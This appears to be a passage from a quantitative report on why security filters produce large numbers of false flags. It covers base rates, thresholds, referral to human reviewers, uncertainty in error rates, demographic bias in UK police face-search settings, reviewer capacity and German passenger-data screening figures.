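The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. Jonas and Harper accepted that pattern searches might work on data known to contain a high proportion of terrorist information. Taipale quoted a blog post in which Jonas had called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of many leads to pursue first. Neither side could cite much operational evidence. When senators asked whether data mining had prevented attacks, Harper (2007) answered in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*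 that secrecy made it difficult to know which programmes used it, let alone whether they worked.

Writers in the debate also confusingly used "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100% minus the precision. Jonas and Harper gave Asher's list a rate of more than 99%, and Taipale gave 94% for an old profile of airline hijackers, because only 6% of the passengers selected for a search were armed. If the profile had wrongly flagged 94% of unarmed passengers, airport staff would have had to search nearly everyone.

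### Filters aimed at known targets

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects and follow their connections. The authorities already suspected two of the hijackers and knew they were in the United States. The 19 men shared addresses, telephone numbers and a frequent flyer number.

Starting with suspects works better largely because it raises the base rate. Suppose that 100,000 of the hypothetical agency's 10 million daily messages involve known suspects or their contacts, and that these include 50 of the 100 messages of interest. The same filter, applied only to this group, would produce 45 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 31%, and the analysts have about 145 messages to read instead of 10,090. But the agency finds only 45 of the 100 messages of interest, because it never screens the other 50. It would miss a plot by people with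 no known connection to a suspect.

This reply to the base-rate argument therefore works only for threats connected to somebody the agency already knows. GCHQ used bulk interception partly to find unknown threats, which requires searching a population in which nearly everyone is innocent.

A list of known targets doesn't guarantee good precision either. *Why EU passenger surveillance fails its purpose* (EDRi, 2019) gives official figures for Austria's passenger information unit. It is a guest post by Epicenter.works, a group that campaigns against the passenger data system. The unit received 7,633,867 records up to mid-May 2019. Its software produced about 490 matches a day that needed further checks, but staff confirmed only 51 in the whole period. The post gives both February and March as the starting month, so the software probably produced between 37,000 and 50,000 matches in total, of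 which staff confirmed one in every 700 to 1,000. The figures do not separate matches with databases from matches with general criteria.

### Two filters in a row

Taipale illustrated his other reply, the chain of filters, with frequent flyer accounts. One filter finds accounts that more than one person uses, though such sharing is usually innocent. The next keeps only those with some connection to a suspected terrorist, such as a telephone number. Investigators look closely only at the accounts that remain.

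The hypothetical agency could likewise pass its 10,090 flagged messages to a second filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the two filters make their mistakes independently, the second keeps 81 of the 90 correct flags and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. The analysts then receive 181 messages a day, 45% of which are of interest, but the agency misses 19 messages of interest a day instead of 10.

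The result is much worse if both filters wrongly flag the same messages. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 innocent messages discuss an attack in a video game, and both filters flag these as a real plot. The second filter also flags 1% of the remaining 8,000, or 80 more. With the 81 correct flags, the analysts receive 2,161 messages, about 12 times as many as before, and precision falls to 3.7%. If the second filter made all the same mistakes as the first, it would not remove any false flags.

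An agency could easily miss this problem in testing. The 2,000 messages are only 0.02% of the day's traffic, so a test of the second filter on ordinary messages could still show a false positive rate of about 1%. The rate is nearly 21% on the innocent messages that the first filter has flagged, and the agency has to test the second filter on those messages to learn how many results its analysts will receive. Two filters are less likely to share mistakes if they use different kinds of data, such as the words of a message and the sender's travel records, than if they both use the same words.

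A chain of two filters misses fewer messages when both filters fail on the same ones. If the second filter would miss only the ten messages that the first missed, it would keep all 90 correct flags, and the chain would miss ten messages instead of 19.

Taipale suggested that investigators could also find some of the people the filters missed by following links from those correctly identified. He cited research on model systems in which a chain of filters combined with link-tracing greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody, but he said that real systems needed more study. Link-tracing would also add to the investigators' work. If each of the 81 correct flags led to 50 contacts, they would have up to 4,050 more people to consider, most of them probably innocent.

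### Why agencies set low thresholds

Axelsson explained that when an agency raises the threshold, the detection rate and the false positive rate both fall.

Suppose the hypothetical agency lowers its threshold, which raises the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Each day, the filter finds five more messages of interest and flags 20,000 more innocent ones, or 4,000 for each additional message of interest. The change makes sense to someone who considers one miss worse than 4,000 false flags, provided that people have time to read the additional messages.

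Many intelligence analysts may well make that judgement. CETaS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (December 2022, lead author Anna Knack) found that they were more willing to accept false positives than misses. According to the passage that Janjeva and colleagues quote, analysts were equally reluctant to risk a miss whether or not they were using machine learning.

The law can have the same effect. Janjeva and colleagues expect that an agency can justify more intrusion on people of no interest when it is investigating a serious threat to life, because people could die if it misses the right person.

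These attitudes make low thresholds likely, but the study was based on interviews and did not measure the settings of working filters. Intelligence agencies do not normally publish those settings, so outsiders cannot check how closely they match analysts' preferences. Low thresholds would also reduce the benefit that Knack expected from machine learning. In UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, she described it as a way to filter out irrelevant information so that analysts could act faster. At the lower threshold in the example, the filter sends them about 30,000 irrelevant messages a day.

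## How does uncertainty in the algorithm change the number to inspect?

Janjeva and colleagues sketched three ways the number of results to inspect might grow as an algorithm becomes less certain. They meant the sketches to prompt discussion, so the curves have no units and are not based on data.

- On a *flattening curve*, the volume levels off near an upper bound, and further uncertainty adds hardly any results. They thought this unlikely in general.
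- On a *steep curve*, the volume climbs faster and faster as uncertainty approaches the most that anyone could accept. They thought this more likely.
- On a *straight line*, every increase in uncertainty adds the same number of results. They suggested that this may be the most desirable case, depending on the slope, especially when uncertainty could be high.

Both curves start above zero, so people would have flagged results to inspect even if the algorithm had no uncertainty. The hypothetical agency that screens 10 million messages a day for 100 of interest would still have 100 flagged messages to read if its filter were perfect.

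### Two overlapping groups of scores

We can test these sketches with a simple model. Suppose the filter scores every message, and the scores of innocent messages form a normal, bell-shaped curve. The scores of messages of interest form another normal curve of the same width, centred higher. Let d be the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of such a curve. The smaller d is, the more the curves overlap and the less we can infer about a message from a middling score.

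To find 90% of the messages of interest, the agency has to put its threshold 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. That point lies d − 1.28 above the centre of the innocent curve, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent messages beyond it:

**f = 1 − Φ(d − 1.28)**

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The agency's original false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a d of 4.37. The middle column of the table shows how the queue grows as the curves move closer together. The last column shows what happens if the agency raises the threshold to keep the queue from growing.

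| Separation (d) | False flags a day if the filter still finds 90 of the 100 | Messages of interest found if false flags stay at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.37 | 10,000 | 90 |
| 4 | 33,000 | 82 |
| 3.5 | 133,000 | 66 |
| 3 | 429,000 | 46 |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 14 |
| 1 | 6.1 million | 2 |
| 0 | 9 million | Fewer than 1 |

The steep curve describes the top half of the table well, and that half covers every filter an agency would want to use. An increase of only 9% in the spread of the scores lowers d from 4.37 to 4, which more than triples the false flags.

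The flattening curve matches the bottom of the table. At a d of zero, the scores contain no information, so catching 90% of the messages of interest requires flagging 90% of all messages. The number of flags can't exceed the number of messages screened, so the rise must slow as it nears that limit. If the scores of a filter with a d of 1 became twice as spread out, its false flags would rise only from 6.1 million to 7.8 million. Nobody would keep such a filter, so Janjeva and colleagues had good reason to call this case unlikely.

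The steep sketch is less accurate about the maximum uncertainty. It shows volume growing without limit as uncertainty approaches some fixed value, but the model has no such value of d. The maximum depends on how many messages the staff can read. Analysts who could read 33,000 messages a day could cope with a d of 4, and four times as many analysts could cope with a d of 3.5.

The relationship is a straight line if the agency measures uncertainty by the false positive rate, because each additional 0.01 percentage point adds 1,000 false flags a day. If it measures uncertainty by the overlap between the curves, the same filter produces the steep curve.

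All three sketches also leave out the choice in the last column. An agency can keep the queue at 10,000 however uncertain the filter becomes, but it will miss more messages of interest. A steady queue is weak evidence that a filter is still working well, because the analysts' workload would stay the same while the filter went from finding 90 messages of interest a day to finding 46.

Real scores do not follow the model exactly. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for the algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs for an unknown face. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a test database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

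| Threshold | Searches for an absent person that returned somebody else | Searches that found the right person | d implied by the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None | 91.9% | Not calculable |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% | 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% | 3.7 |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% | 3.3 |

The false results rise as steeply as the model predicts. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raises detection by 1.6 percentage points and makes false results more than ten times as common. But if the two curves were normal and equally wide, d would be the same at every threshold, and these rates imply a d of about 4.8 at 0.85 and 3.3 at 0.70. An agency that measured its filter at one threshold and used the model to predict the queue at another could be badly wrong. It would do better to count the flags at several thresholds.

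### Referring the doubtful results

An agency can use two thresholds instead of one. The software then clears everything that scores below the lower threshold, accepts everything above the upper one, and passes items with scores in between (the referral band) to a person.

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published the classic rule for when a machine should decline to decide, which computer scientists call the reject option. The machine should decide only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of declining. Suppose that a review costs £5, acting against an innocent person costs £500, missing a message of interest costs £10,000, and reviewers are always right. A 0.05% chance of losing £10,000 is an expected loss of £5, so a person should read a message once its chance of being of interest exceeds 0.05%. A 1% chance of losing £500 is also an expected loss of £5, so once the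 chance exceeds 99%, the software can treat the message as of interest without review.

The two limits are far apart because a miss is so much worse than a review. When the search is for something rare, a referral band can leave almost every flagged message for review. In the two-curve model with a d of 4.37, a message exactly at the agency's threshold has about one chance in 1,900 of being of interest, which is almost the same as the 0.05% limit. Only about seven of the 10,090 messages the filter flags each day pass the 99% limit, so that limit would save the analysts very little work.

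The rule also needs probabilities, which many scores are not. A filter is calibrated if, among all the items to which it gives a 95% chance of being of interest, 95% are. The face-match scores above can't be read this way, and the laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. Even a filter that was well calibrated in training can be useless as a guide in service if items of interest are much rarer there. Suppose that half the training examples were of interest, and the filter learned to give a certain kind of message a 99% chance. Where only one message in 100,000 is of interest, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.1%. An agency that trusted the 99% would act on these messages without anyone having read them, and roughly 1,000 would be innocent for each one of interest.

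In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) studied how the position of the two thresholds affects the review load, which is the number of items whose scores fall between them. They simulated 10,000 items at a time, tried 900 pairs of thresholds and repeated each trial 100 times. They judged the results mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate and equals 1 when both are perfect.

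When half the scores came from a group near zero and half from a group near one, people had to review 20% of the items to reach the best available F1 of about 0.93. Further review helped, but each additional item helped less. For example, if the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, an item with a 50% chance of being of interest is the most valuable to review, because the software would be wrong half the time. Once reviewers reach items with a 3% chance, they have to read about 33 to correct one mistake.

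Precision improved quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while the detection rate improved more gradually. An agency that fears misses most will therefore need to review a larger share of the items than it might expect from the quick gains in precision.

Muric and Minton also tried the method on their company's own software for deciding whether two records describe the same person or thing. They estimated an F1 above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated the expected F1 from the software's own probabilities, assuming these were calibrated. If the software was overconfident, the true score was lower and the right referral band was wider. They also acknowledged that they assumed perfect reviewers. Even in their simulation with the fewest high scores, about three items in ten came from the high-scoring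 group. An agency searching for one message in 100,000 would get much less help from the upper threshold.

### What the best referral rate depends on

In *ALARM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty for language models that do not supply a trustworthy probability. They asked five commercial models to judge whether videos from home security cameras showed anything abnormal. Each video's uncertainty score combined how much the models' descriptions differed, how much their reasoning differed, and how likely they were to change their answers after reading rules written by experts. The system decided the videos with low scores by majority vote and could refer the rest to a person.

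Zhang and colleagues proved that referral helps even if the system picks the items at random, provided that people make fewer mistakes than the machine. The additional benefit of an uncertainty score depends on how closely it tracks the machine's errors. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong and a person can review 50. The person would see about five of the errors with random referral and 50 with a perfect uncertainty score. If the machine is confident in a wrong result, that result gets a low uncertainty score and nobody reviews it.

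They then looked for the best share of items to refer, by minimising a total cost:

**Total cost = λP + Q(P)**

P is the share of items referred to people, λ is the cost of human labour, and Q(P) is the cost of the errors that remain. In an invented example, errors cost £100 a day with no referral, £60 if people review 5% of the items, £40 at 10% and £25 at 20%. If labour costs £1 a day for each percentage point referred, 20% is the cheapest of the four rates, with a total cost of £45 a day. The cheapest rate is 10% if labour costs £3 a point, and 5% if it costs £6. A higher labour cost either lowers the best rate or leaves it unchanged.

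The number of referred items is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain an algorithm is. Two agencies could run the same filter on the same data and inspect very different numbers of items, because the one with more expensive analysts would leave more of the doubtful cases to the software.

An agency could not copy the formula exactly as Zhang and colleagues applied it. Their error term measures how much worse the combined uncertainty score performs than the best of its three parts, rather than the harm from wrong decisions. They also calculated accuracy only on the videos the system kept, which were 95% of the total in most tests. The assumption that people do better is doubtful for some of the rest, because 91 of the 1,203 videos were so ambiguous that people had difficulty deciding whether they were normal. A good uncertainty score would send reviewers many of these videos, where they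 can help least.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the band without relying on calibrated scores. The agency takes labelled examples that the filter did not learn from and finds, roughly, the score that 90% of the examples of interest exceed. It also finds, roughly, the score that 90% of the innocent examples fall below. Software then labels each new message "of interest" if its score is above the first limit and "innocent" if its score is below the second. A person inspects any message that gets both labels or neither.

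The method guarantees that if new messages come from the same source as the examples, the labels will include the right one at least 90% of the time. The agency can choose 99% instead, and the software will then give more messages both labels.

The guarantee has to apply to messages of interest separately. Because those messages are so rare, a filter that labelled everything "innocent" would satisfy almost any overall guarantee without finding any of them. But a separate guarantee requires at least nine known messages of interest for 90%, and at least 99 for 99%, which may be more than an agency has for a rare kind of attack.

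The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the queue. Guaranteeing that the filter will keep 90% of the messages of interest means holding the detection rate at 90%, as the middle column of the two-curve table does. The original filter would still label about 10,090 messages a day "of interest". A worse filter would meet the same guarantee but produce a queue many times longer. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with two methods from this family, but used them to rank the videos by uncertainty, not for the guarantee.

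### How well does the agency know its error rate?

The worked example treats the false positive rate of 0.1% as known. In practice, an agency estimates it by running the filter on a sample of innocent messages and counting how many it flags.

Suppose the filter wrongly flags 10 messages in a test of 10,000. The best estimate of its false-positive rate is 0.1%, with a 95% range from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the true rate were below that range, fewer than 2.5% of such tests would produce ten or more mistakes, and if it were above, fewer than 2.5% would produce ten or fewer. Once the filter is in use, the agency should expect between 4,900 and 18,500 flagged messages a day. It would need nearly four times as many analysts at the top of that range as at the bottom.

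| Innocent messages tested | Wrongly flagged | 95% range for the rate | Total flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | Up to 0.03% | Up to 3,100 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 4,900 to 18,500 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 8,200 to 12,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 9,500 to 10,700 |

A test ten times as large only makes the range about a third as wide, because the precision of a count depends on the square root of the number counted. Running a million test messages is practical, since the hypothetical agency screens that many in under two and a half hours. Labelling them is harder, because somebody has to be reasonably sure that they are innocent.

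The false-flag rate may be above zero even if a test produces no mistakes. If the true rate is f, the chance that n innocent messages all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero mistakes in 10,000 messages is compatible with a rate of 0.03%, or about 3,000 false flags a day. To show with 95% confidence that the filter will produce no more than 1,000 a day, the agency would have to test 30,000 innocent messages without a mistake.

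Uncertainty about the detection rate affects the number of misses far more than the workload. If the filter finds 90 of 100 test messages of interest, the 95% range for its detection rate is about 82% to 95%. The filter could therefore miss from 5 to 18 messages of interest a day, while the queue would grow or shrink by fewer than ten messages.

In the police face-search test, none of the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match at a threshold of 0.90. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.08% for the true false-match rate. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 police searches a month. If all of them were for people not in the database, up to 19 a month could return a false match.

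But the rule assumes independent tests, and the 3,914 searches used photographs of only 401 people, about ten each. Someone who resembles a stranger in the database may do so in every photograph. At a threshold of 0.80, the laboratory reports a false positive rate of 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, about twice what independent searches would produce. The test was therefore about as precise as roughly 1,000 independent searches. If the same is true at 0.90, the upper limit rises to about 0.3%, or 75 searches a month.

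### When the test does not resemble the work

Confidence ranges account only for random sampling error. They assume that the test sample came from the same population as the items the filter will process in use, and security agencies often cannot obtain such a sample.

The face-search test used actors, extras and police cadets, photographed in focus and with their eyes open. Police search with images from CCTV, doorbells and social media. The laboratory says image quality can change the scores, so police may have to adjust the threshold for the images they have.

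The database also held only 180,000 images, while the real one holds about 19 million. More photographs mean more chances of finding a stranger who looks similar. If every image had the same small chance of a false match, the false positive rate would rise from 2.7% to about 94% with the real database. The true figure is probably lower, because some faces resemble many others and cause more than their share of the errors. Even so, an official who used the 2.7% rate to plan staffing could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

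The false match rate also depends on the mix of people in the searches. The laboratory had tested similar numbers of people from different ethnic groups, so it recalculated its results for other mixes. At a threshold of 0.70, 34% of searches for absent people returned a false match when every group counted equally. With the same algorithm and threshold, the rate was 13% for the mix found in police arrest figures. Here the balanced test would have overstated the workload, but an agency would underestimate it if its test left out a group that the filter often wrongly flags. If the hypothetical filter wrongly flags 1% of messages in a dialect that makes up 5% of traffic, and 0.1% of the rest, it will produce about 14,500 false flags a day. A test without the dialect would predict 10,000.

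Even a representative test goes out of date because of what engineers call drift: people adopt new slang and apps, and a news event can fill innocent messages with words that used to be rare. In the two-curve model, if the scores of innocent messages rise by a fifth of a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, false flags increase from 10,000 a day to about 19,000. If the scores rise by half a standard deviation, false flags reach 48,000 a day. Both figures lie outside the range that the agency calculated from its ten mistakes in 10,000. A larger test before the drift would have made that range narrower and more misleading.

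In their framework, Janjeva and colleagues ask whether the training, test and operational data match in detail, completeness and bias, how soon a tool will need retraining, and how the agency monitors its performance. They do not ask for a range on the workload. An agency could produce one by repeating the calculation for each plausible mix of data and amount of drift. This range would usually be much wider than the one from the test alone.

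### The threshold that British police raised and restored

British police have seen in practice how strongly a threshold affects the number of results. Since 2013, investigators with an image of an unknown person have been able to search for the face in the Police National Database. The software returns possible matches from custody photographs, and the Home Office says a trained user and an investigating officer must look at each one.

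The National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm's mistakes fell unevenly. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rates were:

- 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people
- 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men
- 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men
- 0.1% for people aged 42 and over, and between 2.2% and 5.2% for younger groups.

Such a mistake usually harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the searched image, rather than that person. The lookalike becomes a possible suspect and most often belongs to the same demographic group.

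At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group. At 0.85 the false positive rate was 1.2% for black women and 0.0% for white women, and the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant. The test included only 60 black women, so the lack of significance is not strong evidence that the differences would disappear in real use.

The Home Office minister Sarah Jones said in *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that the laboratory had shared its initial findings with the department in March 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to the council's documents,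 the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14% after the change. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision.

The police inspectorate has since confirmed the main events. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of the inspectorate's 2026 inspection, reports that the council told chief constables about the higher setting in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Wilding and Boffey place the reversal in the month after the original decision. The two accounts agree on what the council did and why, and their timing may differ only because they count from different events.

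Police made around 250,000 of these searches in 2024. At that rate, the higher threshold would have cut the number of searches with anything to inspect by three quarters, from about 140,000 a year to 35,000. But the forces had not asked for a smaller workload, and they regarded the missing results as lost leads.

It is unclear how many of those leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would have lost 7% of correct matches. If the police change lost the same share, and every search that still returned something had found the right person, then about 15% of searches had been finding the right person before the change and 41% had been returning only strangers. But correct matches from blurred CCTV images would score lower than those in the test, so the higher threshold may have removed many more of them. The council's documents describe a significant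 loss of operational effectiveness, and the inspectorate found that both false positives and successful matches had fallen. It also found that forces often lacked the information to judge how well they were using the technology, so they probably could not tell how many of each they had lost.

The higher threshold was biased in a different way. At 0.90, the algorithm found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of black people. The police would have made fewer false accusations against black women, but would also have failed more often to identify black suspects, including those whose victims were black.

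The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, detection reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. Big Brother Watch says police are still using the algorithm at biased settings. The inspectorate HMICFRS says in its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, that police have taken steps to address concerns about algorithm bias but must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests.

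The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. It planned to begin operational tests early in 2026. If the new algorithm separates the right person from similar strangers more clearly on real images (a larger d in the two-curve model), police could have fewer false matches to inspect without losing correct ones.

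## How many results can a team review?

A team's review capacity depends on how many people are on duty, how many hours each can spend on reviews, and how long an average review takes:

**Capacity = people × productive hours ÷ time per result**

Suppose the hypothetical agency has 20 reviewers on duty every day. Each spends six hours of a shift reading flagged messages and the rest on breaks, meetings and training. If a message takes five minutes on average, the team can review 20 × 6 × 60 ÷ 5 = 1,440 messages a day. The filter flags 10,090, so the backlog grows by 8,650 a day. After a week it contains about 60,000 messages, and the team would need 42 days to clear them even if the filter flagged nothing new.

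To keep up, the agency would need 140 reviewers on duty. It would have to employ about 230, because someone who works 220 days a year covers only 60% of the days on which messages arrive.

A manager who times a few typical messages can easily underestimate the average review time. Suppose nine messages in ten take two minutes, and the tenth takes 32 because the reviewer has to find a translator or look into the sender. The average is five minutes, so a team that the manager expects to review 3,600 messages a day can review only 1,440. The average also has to include time spent on paperwork, such as recording the reasons that British analysts must give before they open an item.

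Uncertainty about review times adds to uncertainty about how many messages the filter will flag. If the agency knows only that a review takes between four and eight minutes, its 20 reviewers can handle between 900 and 1,800 messages a day. The filter made ten mistakes in a test of 10,000 messages, a result consistent with between 4,900 and 18,500 flags a day. The agency might therefore need as few as 55 reviewers on duty or as many as 410.

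### What a small team misses

The agency can also fit the flags to the team, by raising the threshold until the filter flags only 1,440 messages a day. This requires a false positive rate of about 0.0136%, roughly a seventh of the original 0.1%. In the two-curve model, the threshold moves from 3.09 to 3.64 standard deviations above the centre of the innocent curve. The centre of the other curve is at 4.37, so the detection rate falls from 90% to about 77%:

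**Detection rate = Φ(4.37 − 3.64) = Φ(0.73) ≈ 77%**

The same calculation for other teams shows how slowly detection improves as the team grows.

| Reviewers on duty | Messages they can read a day | False positive rate that fits | Messages of interest found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 360 | 0.003% | 64 |
| 10 | 720 | 0.006% | 71 |
| 20 | 1,440 | 0.014% | 77 |
| 40 | 2,880 | 0.028% | 82 |
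| 80 | 5,760 | 0.057% | 87 |
| 140 | 10,080 | 0.1% | 90 |

The first five reviewers together find 64 messages of interest a day. Increasing the team from 80 to 140 adds three more. To keep another 60 reviewers on duty every day, the agency would have to employ about 100 more people. The agency might accept that cost if one of the three messages could reveal an attack, but it would be hard to justify for minor fraud.

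Improving the filter can help more than adding reviewers. If the distance between the two curves falls from 4.37 to 4, the team of 20 finds 64 messages of interest instead of 77. The number found would fall by about as much if the filter stayed the same and 15 of the 20 reviewers left.

The figures in the table are only a first guess. They are based on the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every message of interest they read, and they depend on the far edge of the innocent curve, where real scores are least likely to follow the model.

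### Why a team needs spare time

A team that can review exactly as many results as arrive on average will still fall behind. Results come in bursts, and a reviewer who has nothing to do on a quiet morning cannot save that time for a busy afternoon.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer. Let ρ be the load, meaning the average rate at which results arrive divided by the average rate at which the reviewer can deal with them. If results arrive at random and review times vary widely (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is:

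**Average wait = average review time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)**

| Load | Wait as a multiple of the review time | Wait if a review takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 8 hours 15 minutes |

Raising utilization from 50% to 80% adds 15 minutes to the wait, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than six hours. At 100% or above, the queue grows without limit.

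Large teams can work closer to full capacity if they share one queue, because a reviewer is usually about to finish. With 20 reviewers and five-minute reviews, the average wait is about a minute and a half at a load of 90%, and 24 minutes at 99%. Much of this advantage disappears if the work needs specialists. If only two of the 20 can read a certain language, and messages in that language keep them busy 90% of the time, those messages wait about 21 minutes on average.

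These waits apply while reviewers are at work. A team that works only by day also starts each morning with the flags that arrived overnight.

Spare time matters even more after a sudden increase in flagged messages. Suppose the team of 20 normally receives 1,368 a day, a load of 95%, and a news event doubles that for one day. The team ends the day 1,296 messages behind. On a normal day it can review only 72 more messages than arrive, so it needs 18 days to catch up. If its usual load were 80%, it would catch up after a similar doubling in three days.

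### When there are too many results to read

If flags exceed capacity every day, some will go unread. A team of 20 that picked 1,440 of the 10,090 flagged messages at random would find about 13 of the 90 messages of interest. With the higher threshold, it would find 77. The team therefore needs a good way to choose which messages to read. GCHQ's analysts had to make such choices constantly, and they left most messages from known targets unread.

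Reading the oldest messages first is fair but not much better than choosing at random. The team still finds about 13 messages of interest a day, with a growing delay. A message that arrives at the end of the first week waits six weeks to be read.

The 20 reviewers could also get through the 10,090 messages a day by shortening each check to about 43 seconds. If they could still recognise more than 77 (86%) of the 90 messages of interest at that speed, they would find more than by raising the threshold and reading carefully. But they would open about 8,600 more innocent messages a day.

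Sometimes a result becomes useless before anyone reads it, even though nobody decided to drop it. *PixSim* simulates this for fraud on Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, where payers cannot reverse transfers. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for an analyst to check, but only for 30 minutes during the day or 60 minutes at night. If nobody has reached a decision by then, the transfer goes through.

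*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated a team of six analysts for whom reviewing every alert would take about 80% of their hours. With a fixed threshold and the hours spread evenly across day and night, 52% of the alerts expired unread. When shifts were matched to when alerts arrived, only 2% expired, with the same total hours. The evenly spread team had too few analysts at busy times and idle analysts at night, which the average load did not show.

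The simulations also compared two rules for choosing what to review. One used fixed thresholds and blocked the most suspicious transfers without review. The other flagged fewer transfers as the queue grew. The fixed rule lost less money with six analysts, but its advantage disappeared with three. This change in staffing shifted the gap between the rules by about 11% of the money that victims stood to lose, in the same direction in all 20 pairs of simulations. Some early runs suggested that the flexible rule would do better with four analysts, but ten further pairs of runs did not confirm this.

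No public source gives review times or accuracy for Pix analysts, so Zeimarani and colleagues had to assume both, including a median review time of six minutes. Their percentages are therefore not forecasts for a real bank. But any team whose work arrives unevenly and has a short deadline will have the same difficulty with shifts. For example, an intelligence message about a meeting tonight needs review before the meeting, even if no regulation sets a deadline.

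### German passenger screening

Germany publishes unusually complete figures on how people review the results of a security filter. Its passenger information unit, at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), checks every match the software finds between airline bookings and police databases or patterns of suspicious travel. The Left party regularly asks for the numbers in parliament, and the federal government has to answer.

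The Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) reports that the system processed 547,988,627 records on 153,701,804 passengers in 2024, counting frequent flyers more than once. There are more records than passengers because airlines can send several for the same flight. The databases produced 207,409 cases for review and the patterns produced 6,831, so about one passenger in 720 led to a case.

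Staff reviewed all 214,240 cases and passed on 89,982, or 42%, to the authorities responsible for acting on them. Officers then found 10,426 passengers who really were the people named in police notices:

- They openly checked 3,908 of them.
- They observed or discreetly checked 2,363.
- In 2,233 cases the notice asked for the person's whereabouts.
- They arrested 1,525.
- They refused entry to 397.

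heise online's *BKA* set the arrests against the 548 million records and called the success rate very low. That ratio mainly reflects how few passengers are wanted, and says little about the reviewers, who never look at most of the records. One arrest for every 140 cases reviewed is a better guide to their work. It still leaves out the other 8,901 people whom officers found, and it doesn't tell us how many of them the police would have found anyway.

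### What the German figures say about capacity

The BKA unit had 93 posts in October 2025, all filled. Dividing the 214,240 cases by 93 gives about 2,300 a year for each post. If each person worked 220 days a year and six productive hours a day, that would be ten or eleven cases a day, at 34 minutes each.

An agency shouldn't copy this rate into the capacity formula, because the unit's staff do more than review flagged results. In 2024 the unit received 4,805 requests from police forces, intelligence services and other countries to search stored passenger data. Staff also have to maintain the patterns, of which 83 were in use in October 2025, and the law requires a review of each at least every six months. Some posts presumably belong to managers. If the unit works around the clock, it needs about five posts for each desk it keeps staffed.

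One case can also contain several matches for the same passenger and flight. Reviewers probably dismiss some cases in seconds and work on others for hours. If the average review took five minutes, as in the worked example, 14 full-time reviewers could have handled the year's cases. The published figures don't show whether the average is closer to five minutes or to 34.

The figures also don't show the maximum number of cases the unit could review. Staff reviewed every case that arrived, so they could handle at least that many. The answers don't give waiting times either, so some reviews may have finished after the passenger had left the airport.

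The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) gives figures for 2025, which show what happens as such a system grows. The table also includes 2023 figures from the Bundesregierung's *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union*. However, the database and pattern rows count individual matches for 2023, but cases for the other two years.

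| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 453.7 million | 548.0 million | 627.9 million |
| Passengers | 125.7 million | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Database results | 377,363 matches | 207,409 cases | 242,427 cases |
| Pattern results | 6,415 matches | 6,831 cases | 4,615 cases |
| Cases passed on | 68,856 | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Handovers from searches for objects | 53,773 | 67,059 | 76,204 |
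| People found | 9,800 | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests | 1,484 | 1,525 | 1,556 |

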